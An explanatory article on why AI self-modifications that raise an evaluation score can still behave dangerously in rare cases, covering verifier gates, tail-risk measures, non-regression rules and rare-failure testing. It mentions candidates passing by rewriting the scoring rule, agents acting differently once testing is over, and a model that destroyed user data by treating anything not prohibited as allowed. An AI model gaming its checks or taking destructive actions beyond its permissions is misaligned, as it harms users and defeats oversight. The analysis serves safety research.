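# Why a self-modification can score well on an evaluation function and still behave dangerously some of the time

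## What does it mean to accept a self-modification on its score?

A self-modification is a lasting change to an AI system's weights, code, tools, memory or instructions that the system itself proposes or makes. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. Today it mostly concerns language models (neural networks that produce text and code) and agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can carry out multi-step tasks. A system that changes itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The usual rule is to score each version and keep a change if it raises the score. A change can raise the score and still make the system act dangerously in some situations.

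*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent at any moment as a pair, (θ, Σ). θ is the weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Σ is the scaffold, which is everything around the network: instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Under the survey's definition, a change to the agent is a self-improvement if it lasts and the agent's own activity causes it. The working state of a single task doesn't count, because the system usually discards it at the end. A note that an agent writes to itself during a task therefore counts only if it persists, for example in a file that the agent reads before every later task. "Self-modification" is a more neutral term for such changes, because it leaves open whether they improve anything.

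### Code, weights and memory

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that controls what the model sees and which commands it can run. The agent can edit this program like any other. In the experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one such edit replaced a tool that could only show or overwrite whole files with one that shows chosen lines and replaces chosen passages.

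Changes to a model's weights are harder to picture. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage and had it write statements that follow from it. A standard training procedure then adjusted the model's weights on those statements. They tested the change by asking the model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again, and report that accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did not use a training procedure. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a programming session and its graded answers to practice math problems, and the model wrote new values into the weights directly. One of its edits raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen before.

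A system can change its stored rules and memories without changing its network. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a design in which a separate component reviews the record of a failed task, finds the cause (e.g. a wrong date format in a request to another program) and writes a short "lesson". When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the lesson from memory and adds it to the start of the model's input. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a larger version, a playbook of strategies that the system keeps extending and tidying. OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously, updates both its knowledge base and its instructions, according to the survey *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025).

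These forms differ in how much of the system's behaviour a change can affect. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context, and changes to the weights as slower and more global. A lesson about date formats affects behaviour only when the system retrieves it, so a test whose tasks never trigger that retrieval would not measure the lesson's effect. An edit to the weights can affect any answer the model gives.

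### The accept-or-reject loop

The version now in use is the incumbent, and the modified version that might replace it is the candidate. The verifier, or gate, is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. One round of the loop runs as follows:

1. The system proposes a candidate.
2. The verifier scores the candidate on a set of test situations.
3. The verifier compares that score with the incumbent's score, ideally on the same situations.
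4. If the candidate wins by whatever margin the rule demands, it becomes the new incumbent. If not, the system discards it and the old incumbent stays.

The next round starts from whichever version is then in place.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the model answer the same problems with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance element in a model's output), so that luck affects the two sides as equally as possible. For each problem *i*, the difference *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the candidate's share of correct answers minus the incumbent's. The estimated improvement is the mean of all the *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, reported with a standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could have moved it. The test also counts the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which the mean does not reveal. In the stricter of their two protocols, the edit is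 tested again on reserved problems that the model can neither read nor use before the model submits or withdraws it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions under this protocol. Under the looser protocol, in which the model alone decides, a smaller model of the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require the system to freeze the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule before it collects the evidence for its decision. A candidate that came out best of many on one set of problems probably owes part of its lead to luck on those problems, and fresh evidence removes that advantage. They also put the scoring program, the access to test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can alter, because a candidate could otherwise pass by rewriting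 the scoring rule. Finally, they ask for a precise statement of what the system is adopting, because evidence that one trained version beats the incumbent does not show that its training procedure would produce a better version next time.

Real systems vary the loop. Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of many past versions and branch off from any of them. *ENGRAM* (2026), a method for moving an agent's stored experience into its weights, uses its gate to decide when the agent can safely delete the stored records. The gate compares the updated model working without the records to the old model working with them.

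### The score as an average

An evaluation function, or score, is a rule that gives each version a number, usually an average over many test situations. Wu and colleagues write it as

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}[r(s, Z)]$$

where *s* is a version of the system, *Z* is a situation drawn at random, and *r*(*s*, *Z*) is the result that version *s* achieves in situation *Z*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, i.e. the average over all situations, with each one weighted by how often it occurs. Those frequencies make up the situation distribution. A candidate *c* counts as an improvement on *s* when *U*(*c*) is greater than *U*(*s*).

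Suppose 70% of the messages reaching an email assistant ask for an appointment and 30% ask for a document. The current version handles 80% of the appointments and 60% of the documents correctly, so its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. A candidate version that handles 90% of the appointments and the same 60% of the documents correctly scores 0.81. If documents made up 70% of the messages instead, the two versions would score 0.66 and 0.69, and the gain would shrink from 0.07 to 0.03 although neither version behaves differently. The score therefore depends on how someone chooses to weight the situations as well as on the system. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the choice of distribution among the questions that any such formula leaves open.

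Outside small examples, nobody can compute *U* exactly, so a verifier estimates it from a sample. A language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so Fan and colleagues define accuracy as an average over problems and, within each problem, over the answers the model might give. A version that always fails in one rare situation can therefore get the same score as one that occasionally fails in a common situation.

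Scoring of this kind is a form of abstract evaluation, which judges a version by a summary property, such as expected utility, without examining each act that the version would perform. One reason for judging this way is that nobody can list every situation that a general-purpose agent will meet. Another is that the version may be more capable than its evaluator. In *Vingean reflection*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves and had good grounds to believe that it would try to win. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in a MIRI report also titled *Vingean Reflection*, argue that a system improving on itself is always in the programmers'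 position, because a system that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

Deep Blue's programmers were right, and an abstract judgement can be sound, but only about the property it concerns. This limits what counts as an error. A false acceptance means adopting a candidate that fails the standard the verifier is meant to enforce. Wu and colleagues, who call this a false commitment, require a strictly higher *U*, so adopting a candidate that only matches the incumbent is a mistake. But if the standard is a higher average, adopting a candidate whose average really is higher is not a mistake by that standard, however the candidate behaves at its worst.

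### Verification by proof and by test

A verifier can work by proof or by test. The classic proof-based design is the Gödel machine, described by Schmidhuber (2003) in *Gödel Machines*. It is a program that rewrites itself only after proving, from axioms about its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, that the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code alone. A verifier that works by test runs the candidate and looks at the results. Either method can supply a certificate, meaning evidence that a stated claim about a candidate holds, with certainty or up to a stated chance of error. Even a proof can concern an average, since the utility in Schmidhuber's main formula is an expected value. Most present-day systems rely on tests because useful proofs about neural networks are hard to obtain. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, warned that average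 fitness on a set of test problems is not a suitable standard for self-modifications that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. The warning does not apply to changes whose failure would be tolerable. Readers immediately disputed whether better statistics could meet the objection.

### Where score and behaviour come apart

A candidate can earn a higher score than the incumbent and still act dangerously in four different ways:

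- The average hides the harm: the tests include the dangerous situation and the candidate does badly in it, but gains elsewhere outweigh the loss.
- The test lacks the case: the dangerous situation is so rare or so unexpected that no test includes it.
- The score measures the wrong thing: it tracks a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, and the candidate raises the proxy without delivering the thing itself.
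- Use differs from testing: after adoption the system meets other situations than the tests contained, or acts differently because it can tell that the test is over.

Several of these problems can affect the same candidate, and fixing one may do nothing for another. Reading the individual results as well as the average reveals losses that were hidden by gains elsewhere, but not failures in situations that nobody tested. Adding more tests makes a missing case less likely, but if the tests reward the wrong thing, having more of them will reward it more reliably.

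Tail risk is harm concentrated in a small share of situations. One way to guard against it is to have the verifier check a list of protected cases as well as the score. A protected case is a situation that the incumbent handles well and that the candidate must not handle worse, even if it improves elsewhere. The list only helps with situations that someone thought to include.

An agent that is "dangerous some of the time" might delete the wrong files in one run out of three, or in one run out of a billion. A few dozen test runs will almost certainly expose the first fault, and the candidate can then be rejected. Even a million test runs would most likely miss the second, so protection has to come from something other than more testing of the same kind, such as limits on what the agent can delete or an argument about how its code works. How much a given rate matters also depends on how often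 the agent runs and how much harm the fault does. An agent that performs a million runs a day will hit a one-in-a-billion fault about once every three years, which may be acceptable if the fault loses a file but not if it could kill thousands of people.

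## How can the average rise while the worst behaviour gets worse?

Suppose a coding agent solves 80% of the tasks people give it, and its failures waste the user's time but never destroy data. The agent proposes a change to itself, and the new version solves 90% of tasks. But in 1 task out of 10,000, the new version destroys the user's data, for example by running a cleanup command in the wrong folder. Its other failures, 9.99% of tasks, still only waste time. These numbers are made up, and for now suppose the verifier knows them exactly, so luck in testing plays no part.

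Many tests of coding agents give a task 1 point if the agent solves it and 0 if it doesn't. The incumbent then averages 0.80 and the candidate 0.90, so the candidate wins by 0.10. A task that ends in destroyed data gets 0, the same as a task the agent gave up on, so the candidate's average would be no different if it had given up on those tasks instead of destroying data.

Suppose instead that destroying data is as bad as losing *C* solved tasks, so that such a task scores −*C*. The candidate's average becomes

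$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.0999 \times 0 + 0.0001 \times (-C) = 0.9 - \frac{C}{10{,}000}$$

which drops below the incumbent's 0.80 once *C* is greater than 1,000. A plain count gives the same figure. Over a million tasks the candidate solves 100,000 more tasks than the incumbent and destroys data about 100 times, which makes 1,000 extra solved tasks for each loss of data. That might be a fair price for a folder of temporary files. It is a terrible one for a company's only copy of its customer records.

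The rate of 1 in 10,000 is not far from rates that developers have reported. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article about file deletions by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's system card (the safety report published with it) gives a rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulations of about 1 in 5,300 (0.019%), compared with about 1 in 33,000 (0.003%) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained both models, so this is not a case of self-modification, and rates in simulation may differ from rates in use. The card's explanation, as quoted in the article, is still relevant: the model is overeager to complete the task, and treats anything the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed. An agent that continues where another would stop and ask will probably finish more tasks, so the higher score and the destroyed files may have the same cause.

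### Bounded scores

With *C* at 10,000, the candidate's average is −0.10 against the incumbent's 0.80, so a verifier that compares averages rejects it. The mistake was therefore in the scores being averaged, not in the use of an expected value. If an ordinary failure already gets 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, anything worse can only get 0 too.

A bounded scale can reflect the true stakes if the catastrophe scores 0. If destroyed data scores 0, a solved task 1, and an ordinary failure 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, the incumbent averages about 0.99998 and the candidate about 0.99989, so the incumbent wins, as it should. But solving a task instead of failing at it then adds only 0.0001 points, and the verifier has to measure averages to the fifth decimal place to tell the two versions apart. The 0-to-1 scale that Wu and colleagues use is therefore not a defect in itself, because the ranking depends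 on which outcome scores 0.

The rarer the harm, the larger the penalty needed to lower the average score. Suppose a change raises the share of solved tasks by *g* and does harm in a share *p* of tasks, and each harm counts as a loss of *C* solved tasks. The average falls only if *C* is greater than *g*/*p*. For a gain of 0.10 and a harm that happens once in a billion tasks, *C* must be more than 100 million. A penalty of 50 solved tasks would look strict, but it would not change the decision even if the harm happened once in 10,000 tasks, because *C* would have to be more than 1,000.

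Harms also differ in size, so one value of *C* for all of them is crude. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describes a common remedy, a staircase of penalties. The modeller sets several damage thresholds, and each time the total passes one, the penalty for each further unit of damage rises. Deleting a thousand files can then carry more than a thousand times the penalty for deleting one. Rockafellar warns that it's hard to predict what mix of outcomes a given set of penalties will lead to. Someone also has to choose the penalties, and the person who wants the extra solved tasks may not be the person whose data is at risk.

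### Criteria for the worst outcomes

A verifier can also assess the bad outcomes separately, so that many solved tasks can't offset them. These criteria are easier to describe in terms of losses. If the loss is 1 minus the score, a solved task has a loss of 0, an ordinary failure has a loss of 1 and, with *C* at 10,000, destroyed data has a loss of 10,001.

**Worst case.** This criterion compares the largest loss that each version can cause. That loss is 1 for the incumbent and 10,001 for the candidate, so the verifier rejects the candidate. The criterion needs no probabilities, and it needs no exact *C* as long as destroyed data counts as worse than a failure. But it would also reject a version that destroys data once in a trillion tasks, whatever else that version does well. Rockafellar gives the example of a structure that has to withstand storms or earthquakes. There may be no design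 that is certain to hold, in which case a builder who insists on certainty can't build anything. Similarly, any agent with permission to delete files presumably has some chance of deleting the wrong ones. If the incumbent has such a chance too, both versions have the same worst case, and the criterion doesn't distinguish a version that destroys data in 1 task out of 10 from one that does so in 1 out of 10 million.

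**A limit on the probability of harm.** The verifier sets the highest rate of harm it will accept and rejects every candidate above it. A limit of 1 in 100,000 excludes the candidate in the example, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows it. This avoids having to decide how many solved tasks would make up for destroyed data, but it requires someone to define the harm and measure it separately from the main score. Developers have begun to treat such harm separately. OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, has a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions". Rockafellar objects that such limits take too little account of how bad a violation is. Deleting one file and wiping a backup server each count as one violation.

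In finance, the same idea takes the form of value at risk, the lowest number that the loss stays at or below with a chosen probability. At 99%, the value at risk is 1 for both the incumbent and the candidate, because destroyed data makes up only 0.01% of outcomes and the measure ignores the worst 1% of outcomes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this as a reason not to use value at risk where catastrophes are rare. In the example, the measure would differ between the two only if the chosen probability were above 99.99%.

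Two parts of an agent can also each meet a limit of this kind while their combination breaks it. Suppose the limit is 1% and the verifier checks two tools separately, each of which destroys data in 0.6% of tasks. Both tools pass, but an agent that uses both in every task destroys data in about 1.2% of tasks if the two faults are independent. Rockafellar explains that value at risk lacks subadditivity, the property that the risk of a combination is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts.

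**Conditional value at risk** is the mean loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%, so it rises when the losses in those cases rise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proposed it as a way to choose investment portfolios with less risk of high losses. Suppose an ordinary failure counts as a loss of 1 and destroying data counts as a loss of 10,001. In 10,000 tasks, the candidate destroys data once and has 999 ordinary failures. Its worst 100 tasks are the one with destroyed data and 99 of the ordinary failures, and their mean loss is (10,001 + 99)/100 = 101. The incumbent has 2,000 ordinary failures and never destroys data, so the mean loss in its worst 100 tasks is 1.

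The worst 1% has to contain exactly 1% of the tasks, which is why only 99 of the 999 ordinary failures go into the sum. A popular shortcut is to average every loss that is at least as large as the value at risk. That would bring in all 999 and give 11 instead of 101. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, shows the same thing with losses of 0, 10 and 50 that have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The exact mean loss in the worst 10% is 30, and the shortcut gives 20. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that works for any distribution of losses:

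$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{t}\left\{\,t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, L - t)\big]\right\}$$

where *L* is the loss, α is the share of worst cases and "inf" means the lowest value that the bracket can take as *t* varies. For the candidate the lowest value is at *t* = 1. Only destroyed data exceeds a loss of 1, by 10,000 and with probability 0.0001, so the expected excess is 1. Dividing by 0.01 gives 100, and adding *t* gives 101 again.

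Conditional value at risk depends a good deal on the share of worst tasks it averages over. The candidate's mean loss is 1.1 over all tasks, 11 over the worst tenth, 101 over the worst hundredth and 10,001 over the worst ten-thousandth. Varying the share can therefore move the measure anywhere from the plain average to the worst case.

Measuring the tail doesn't help if the score treats destroyed data as an ordinary failure. Every loss is then 0 or 1, the worst 1% of tasks has a mean loss of 1 for both versions, and the candidate passes. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

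| Criterion | Destroyed data costs 10,000 solved tasks: incumbent / candidate | Destroyed data counts as an ordinary failure: incumbent / candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.80 / −0.10 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Largest loss | 1 / 10,001 | 1 / 1 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% | 1 / 101 | 1 / 1 |

Conditional value at risk can lead a verifier to reject a version that is better on average. At *C* = 500, the candidate's average is 0.85, which is still higher than the incumbent's with the harm fully counted. But its mean loss in the worst 1% is 6, against 1 for the incumbent, so a verifier that uses only this measure rejects it. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether one thinks that solving tasks for some users can make up for destroying other users' data. The measure can also miss ordinary progress. A version that solves 98% of tasks and never destroys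 anything still has a mean loss of 1 in its worst 1%, the same as the incumbent. In practice, a verifier would have to combine this measure with the average, for instance by requiring a higher average and a mean loss in the worst 1% that is no higher.

### Updates that break what used to work

These criteria all measure how often each outcome occurs, but not which tasks go wrong. A non-regression rule compares the two versions case by case and accepts a candidate only if no protected case gets worse.

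Suppose the example candidate destroys data only when a folder name contains a space, and the protected cases include such a task. If the incumbent solves the task, the candidate scores 0 where the incumbent scored 1, and the verifier rejects the candidate. This works even if *C* is unknown and the score is only 0 or 1. But if the incumbent fails the task without causing harm, both versions score 0 and the rule detects no regression. A protected case meant to guard against harm therefore has to check that the agent caused none (e.g. that files outside the project folder are unchanged) as well as whether it solved the task.

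The problem is older than self-modifying agents. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make worse decisions than before.

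Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with paid workers in a game. An AI partner recommended whether to label an object as defective, and the worker could accept the recommendation or pay for the correct answer. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the partner's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Compared with teams whose partner received no update, teams did worse when the update introduced errors on objects that the old version had handled correctly, and better when it introduced no new errors. This gives one reason to count a new error as worse than an old one, because people have already adapted to the old ones.

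They also tested an ordinary update, in which a model trained on 5,000 examples replaces one trained on 200. They measured the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right. For one type of model that predicts deaths in hospital, the share was only 40%, although the new model was clearly better overall.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term "negative flips" for such losses, where the old model is right and the new one is wrong. They trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of its weights. Each version was right on 78.3% of the images, but the two differed on 10.4%. If the flips split evenly between the two directions, moving from one version to the other causes new errors on 5.2% of all images with no change in the average. Replacing a much older and weaker classifier with a modern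 one still caused new errors on 3%.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) later found the same pattern in security, where a new model can lose the old one's resistance to manipulated inputs on particular samples. For language model updates, *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) above 60% for some combinations of update and task. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

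By Yan and colleagues' numbers, a strict rule against every negative flip would forbid replacing a classifier with a retrained copy of itself. A developer can instead reduce the flips during training. Yan and colleagues added a term that pulls the new model towards the old one, mainly on examples that the old one got right. In one experiment this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little and the last ones reduced it a lot.

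### Non-regression rules for agents

In self-modifying agents, the gate has to deal with these losses one change at a time. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit their own instructions document, with a gate that keeps any edit that raises the average score on a set of test items. Across five benchmarks and four language models, after accepted edits, the agents failed between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items they had already solved. Some of these failures were probably chance, since an agent can solve an item once and fail it on a second attempt even when its instructions haven't changed.

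Their own gate counts wins (items that the edit fixes) and regressions (items that it breaks). It accepts an edit only under three conditions:

- The number of wins is greater than λ times the number of regressions, where λ is at least 1.
- The wins exceed λ times the regressions by more than chance would explain.
- The share of solved items that the edit breaks stays under a cap.

With λ = 1, eight wins and no regressions are enough, but five wins and three regressions are not, because eight flips of a fair coin give at least five heads 36% of the time. The new, stricter gate reduced the regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. The resulting agents also had higher final scores in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Wang and colleagues warn that the gate can miss small but consistent improvements, because it counts wins and ignores their size.

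The weight λ resembles *C*, but it applies equally to every broken task. Suppose the candidate from the example breaks only the tasks in which it destroys data, so that it has 1,001 wins and one regression in 10,000 tasks. If the gate is set so that luck alone gets an edit through at most 5% of the time, λ would have to be above about 210 to stop the candidate. At that setting, one harmless regression would also block an edit with a thousand wins.

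Other designs apply the rule to groups of cases. *Self-Harness* (2026), in which an agent edits its own harness, or scaffold, splits the test tasks into two sets and uses only one to inform the edits. An edit must improve at least one set, and the gate rejects any edit that makes either set worse, even if the total number of solved tasks rises. *ESCROW* (2026) requires the candidate to keep nearly all of the baseline's score in every category of case. The guarantee is exact for cases the system has just run, but only probabilistic for older cases left out of that round's sample.

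Applying the rule to groups of cases makes it more tolerant, but a new failure can then be hidden by its group's average, just as it can be by the overall average. A rule can also be too strict. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, for one kind of acceptance rule, no modification can pass, however good, if the threshold is too high.

### The Self-Healing Harness study

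*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts how often an agent's own repairs break something else. The paper's system scores an agent while it works and posts a notice when the scores stall or drop. The agent can then look at what went wrong and write itself a rule in ordinary language. A gate that the agent can't edit determines whether the rule becomes permanent.

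The gate's main test replays up to three recorded sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two protected cases, with the new rule in force. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as task completion and the correctness of tool calls. The rule passes if the measure it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. No improvement, however large, can offset such a fall. When a replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate instead checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions, without using any protected cases.

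The study compared agents with and without the system in 16 matched pairs of runs, covering four language models and four sets of tasks (using apps, working at a command line, handling customer service for an airline, and doing the same for a shop). The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had improved the result on the failure it was written for but made a protected case worse. A gate based only on the original failure would have accepted all 211.

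The 55% is a share of rejections, so it does not mean that most of the agents' rules did damage. Replays also led to about 420 acceptances, so about a third of the roughly 630 rules that fixed their own failure in a replay broke a protected case. The true share could be higher, because the gate replayed at most two protected cases per round and did not pick them for their relevance to the rule. It could also be lower, because the agents behave partly at random and the gate didn't repeat its replays, so some drops of just over 0.05 may be noise. About two thirds of the rules that the gate kept came in through the fallback, which did not check protected cases.

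Agents with the system completed more of their tasks on average in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The comparison can't show that the gate caused the improvement, because the agents without the system wrote no rules and Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that keeps every rule, which they name as the main missing experiment. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

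Testing each rule separately did not always prevent an overall decline. In one run, the agent was 0.017 ahead of its unmodified counterpart in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 behind it in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check, which replays all stored cases with all active rules in force, missed this decline because it flags only a drop of at least 0.05 on a single stored case. The decline was a smaller average loss across all the tasks in the run, including those that were not stored.

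This gate would be very unlikely to stop the data-destroying candidate, because five replayed sessions have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks. The gate also measures reliability, not safety, and Tayebati and colleagues state that their guarantees can't exclude unmeasured safety violations or failures from irreversible actions. The gate can also reject a safety improvement. In one of their examples, an agent keeps applying a destructive action to the wrong file and writes itself the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action." If that rule fixes the failure but lowers the score on one protected case by more than the margin, the gate discards it.

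## How many tests would it take to find a rare danger?

A short calculation shows how many tests it would take to catch a fault as rare as the one in the data-destroying candidate.

Suppose a version fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another. The version passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, two tests with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* tests with probability

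$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ tests}) = (1-p)^n$$

For the candidate that destroys data in 1 task out of 10,000, this gives 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.905, so 1,000 tests miss the fault about 90% of the time. Even 10,000 tests miss it about 37% of the time, although they produce one failure on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the verifier needs about 30,000 tests (ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956).

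| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 3 billion |

### The rule of three

Each number of tests in the last column is about three divided by the failure rate. The condition (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 becomes *np* ≈ 3 because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*. Solving for *p* instead gives the rule of three: if *n* tests show no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the failure rate of the data-destroying candidate.

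"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely a high rate was before the tests. For 99% confidence, the three becomes 4.6.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives examples of developers and researchers reporting zero failures. One study of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

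Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. If the tests produce *k* failures, chance alone typically moves the estimated rate by about 1/√*k* of its value, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs 100 failures. If 1 test in 10,000 fails, getting that many takes about a million tests.

Comparing two versions also takes many tests. Suppose the current version destroys data once in 20,000 tasks and the modified version once in 10,000. With 100,000 tests of each, the verifier would expect 5 failures from one and 10 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With a million tests of each, it would expect 50 and 100, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Reichherzer and colleagues had this problem with a model they had trained to write more secure code. Two thousand outputs from each version usually contained no failures, and it took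 a few hundred thousand outputs in total to confirm that the training had made failures rarer.

These numbers hold only if every test draws a fresh situation from those that occur in use. Suppose the candidate always destroys data in one situation out of 10,000 and never in any other. A verifier that runs 100 different tasks 300 times each does 30,000 runs but tries only 100 situations, so it misses the fault 99% of the time. Repeating a task helps only if the fault depends on chance within the run. The numbers also depend on the verifier recognising failures, because an agent that deletes a file nobody checks will pass.

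### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before anyone had it with language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft, and one of 10<sup>−12</sup> failures per hour for a safety processor in urban trains. Even at a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the aircraft requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

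In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a slightly stricter case, a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure would also be too few to measure the rate with any precision.

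As programmers repeatedly test a program and fix the fault that caused each failure, the failure rate falls. A "reliability growth model" fits a curve to this fall and extrapolates from it. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% at the start and 0.08% after programmers had removed six bugs. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is 2.78 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. On the fitted curve, the programmers would reach this after removing 23 bugs, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the data set, this testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

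Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Each accepted self-modification is a new fix in this sense, so evidence that the incumbent ran safely for a million tasks does not carry over to a candidate with different weights, unless there is some reason to think the change left the relevant behaviour unaffected.

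Developers can copy software agents more cheaply than flight computers and run the copies in parallel. A million copies would cut the wait for a first failure from 1,141,550 years to a little over one year. Systems that act rarely are also easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.14 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 32 years for one that receives one input an hour. But an agent's task can take minutes or hours and cost money to run. At an assumed 10 cents per run, 30,000 runs cost $3,000 and 3 billion runs cost $300 million, and the verifier would have to pay this for every candidate.

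So plain testing can find a danger that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a billion. To find rarer dangers, a verifier has to learn more from each test than whether it passed or failed.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how close each test came to a failure. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5 times out of 1,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.5%, though a single test would almost certainly record a pass. For a fixed output, such as one particular sentence of instructions, the tester can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. For anything broader, the tester has to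 ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

The forecast then works as follows:

1. The tester draws *m* queries, say 1,000, from the kind of queries the model will receive in use, and measures the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. The tester turns each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester notes what share *S* of the queries scored at least as high.
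4. The tester fits a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to these ten points.
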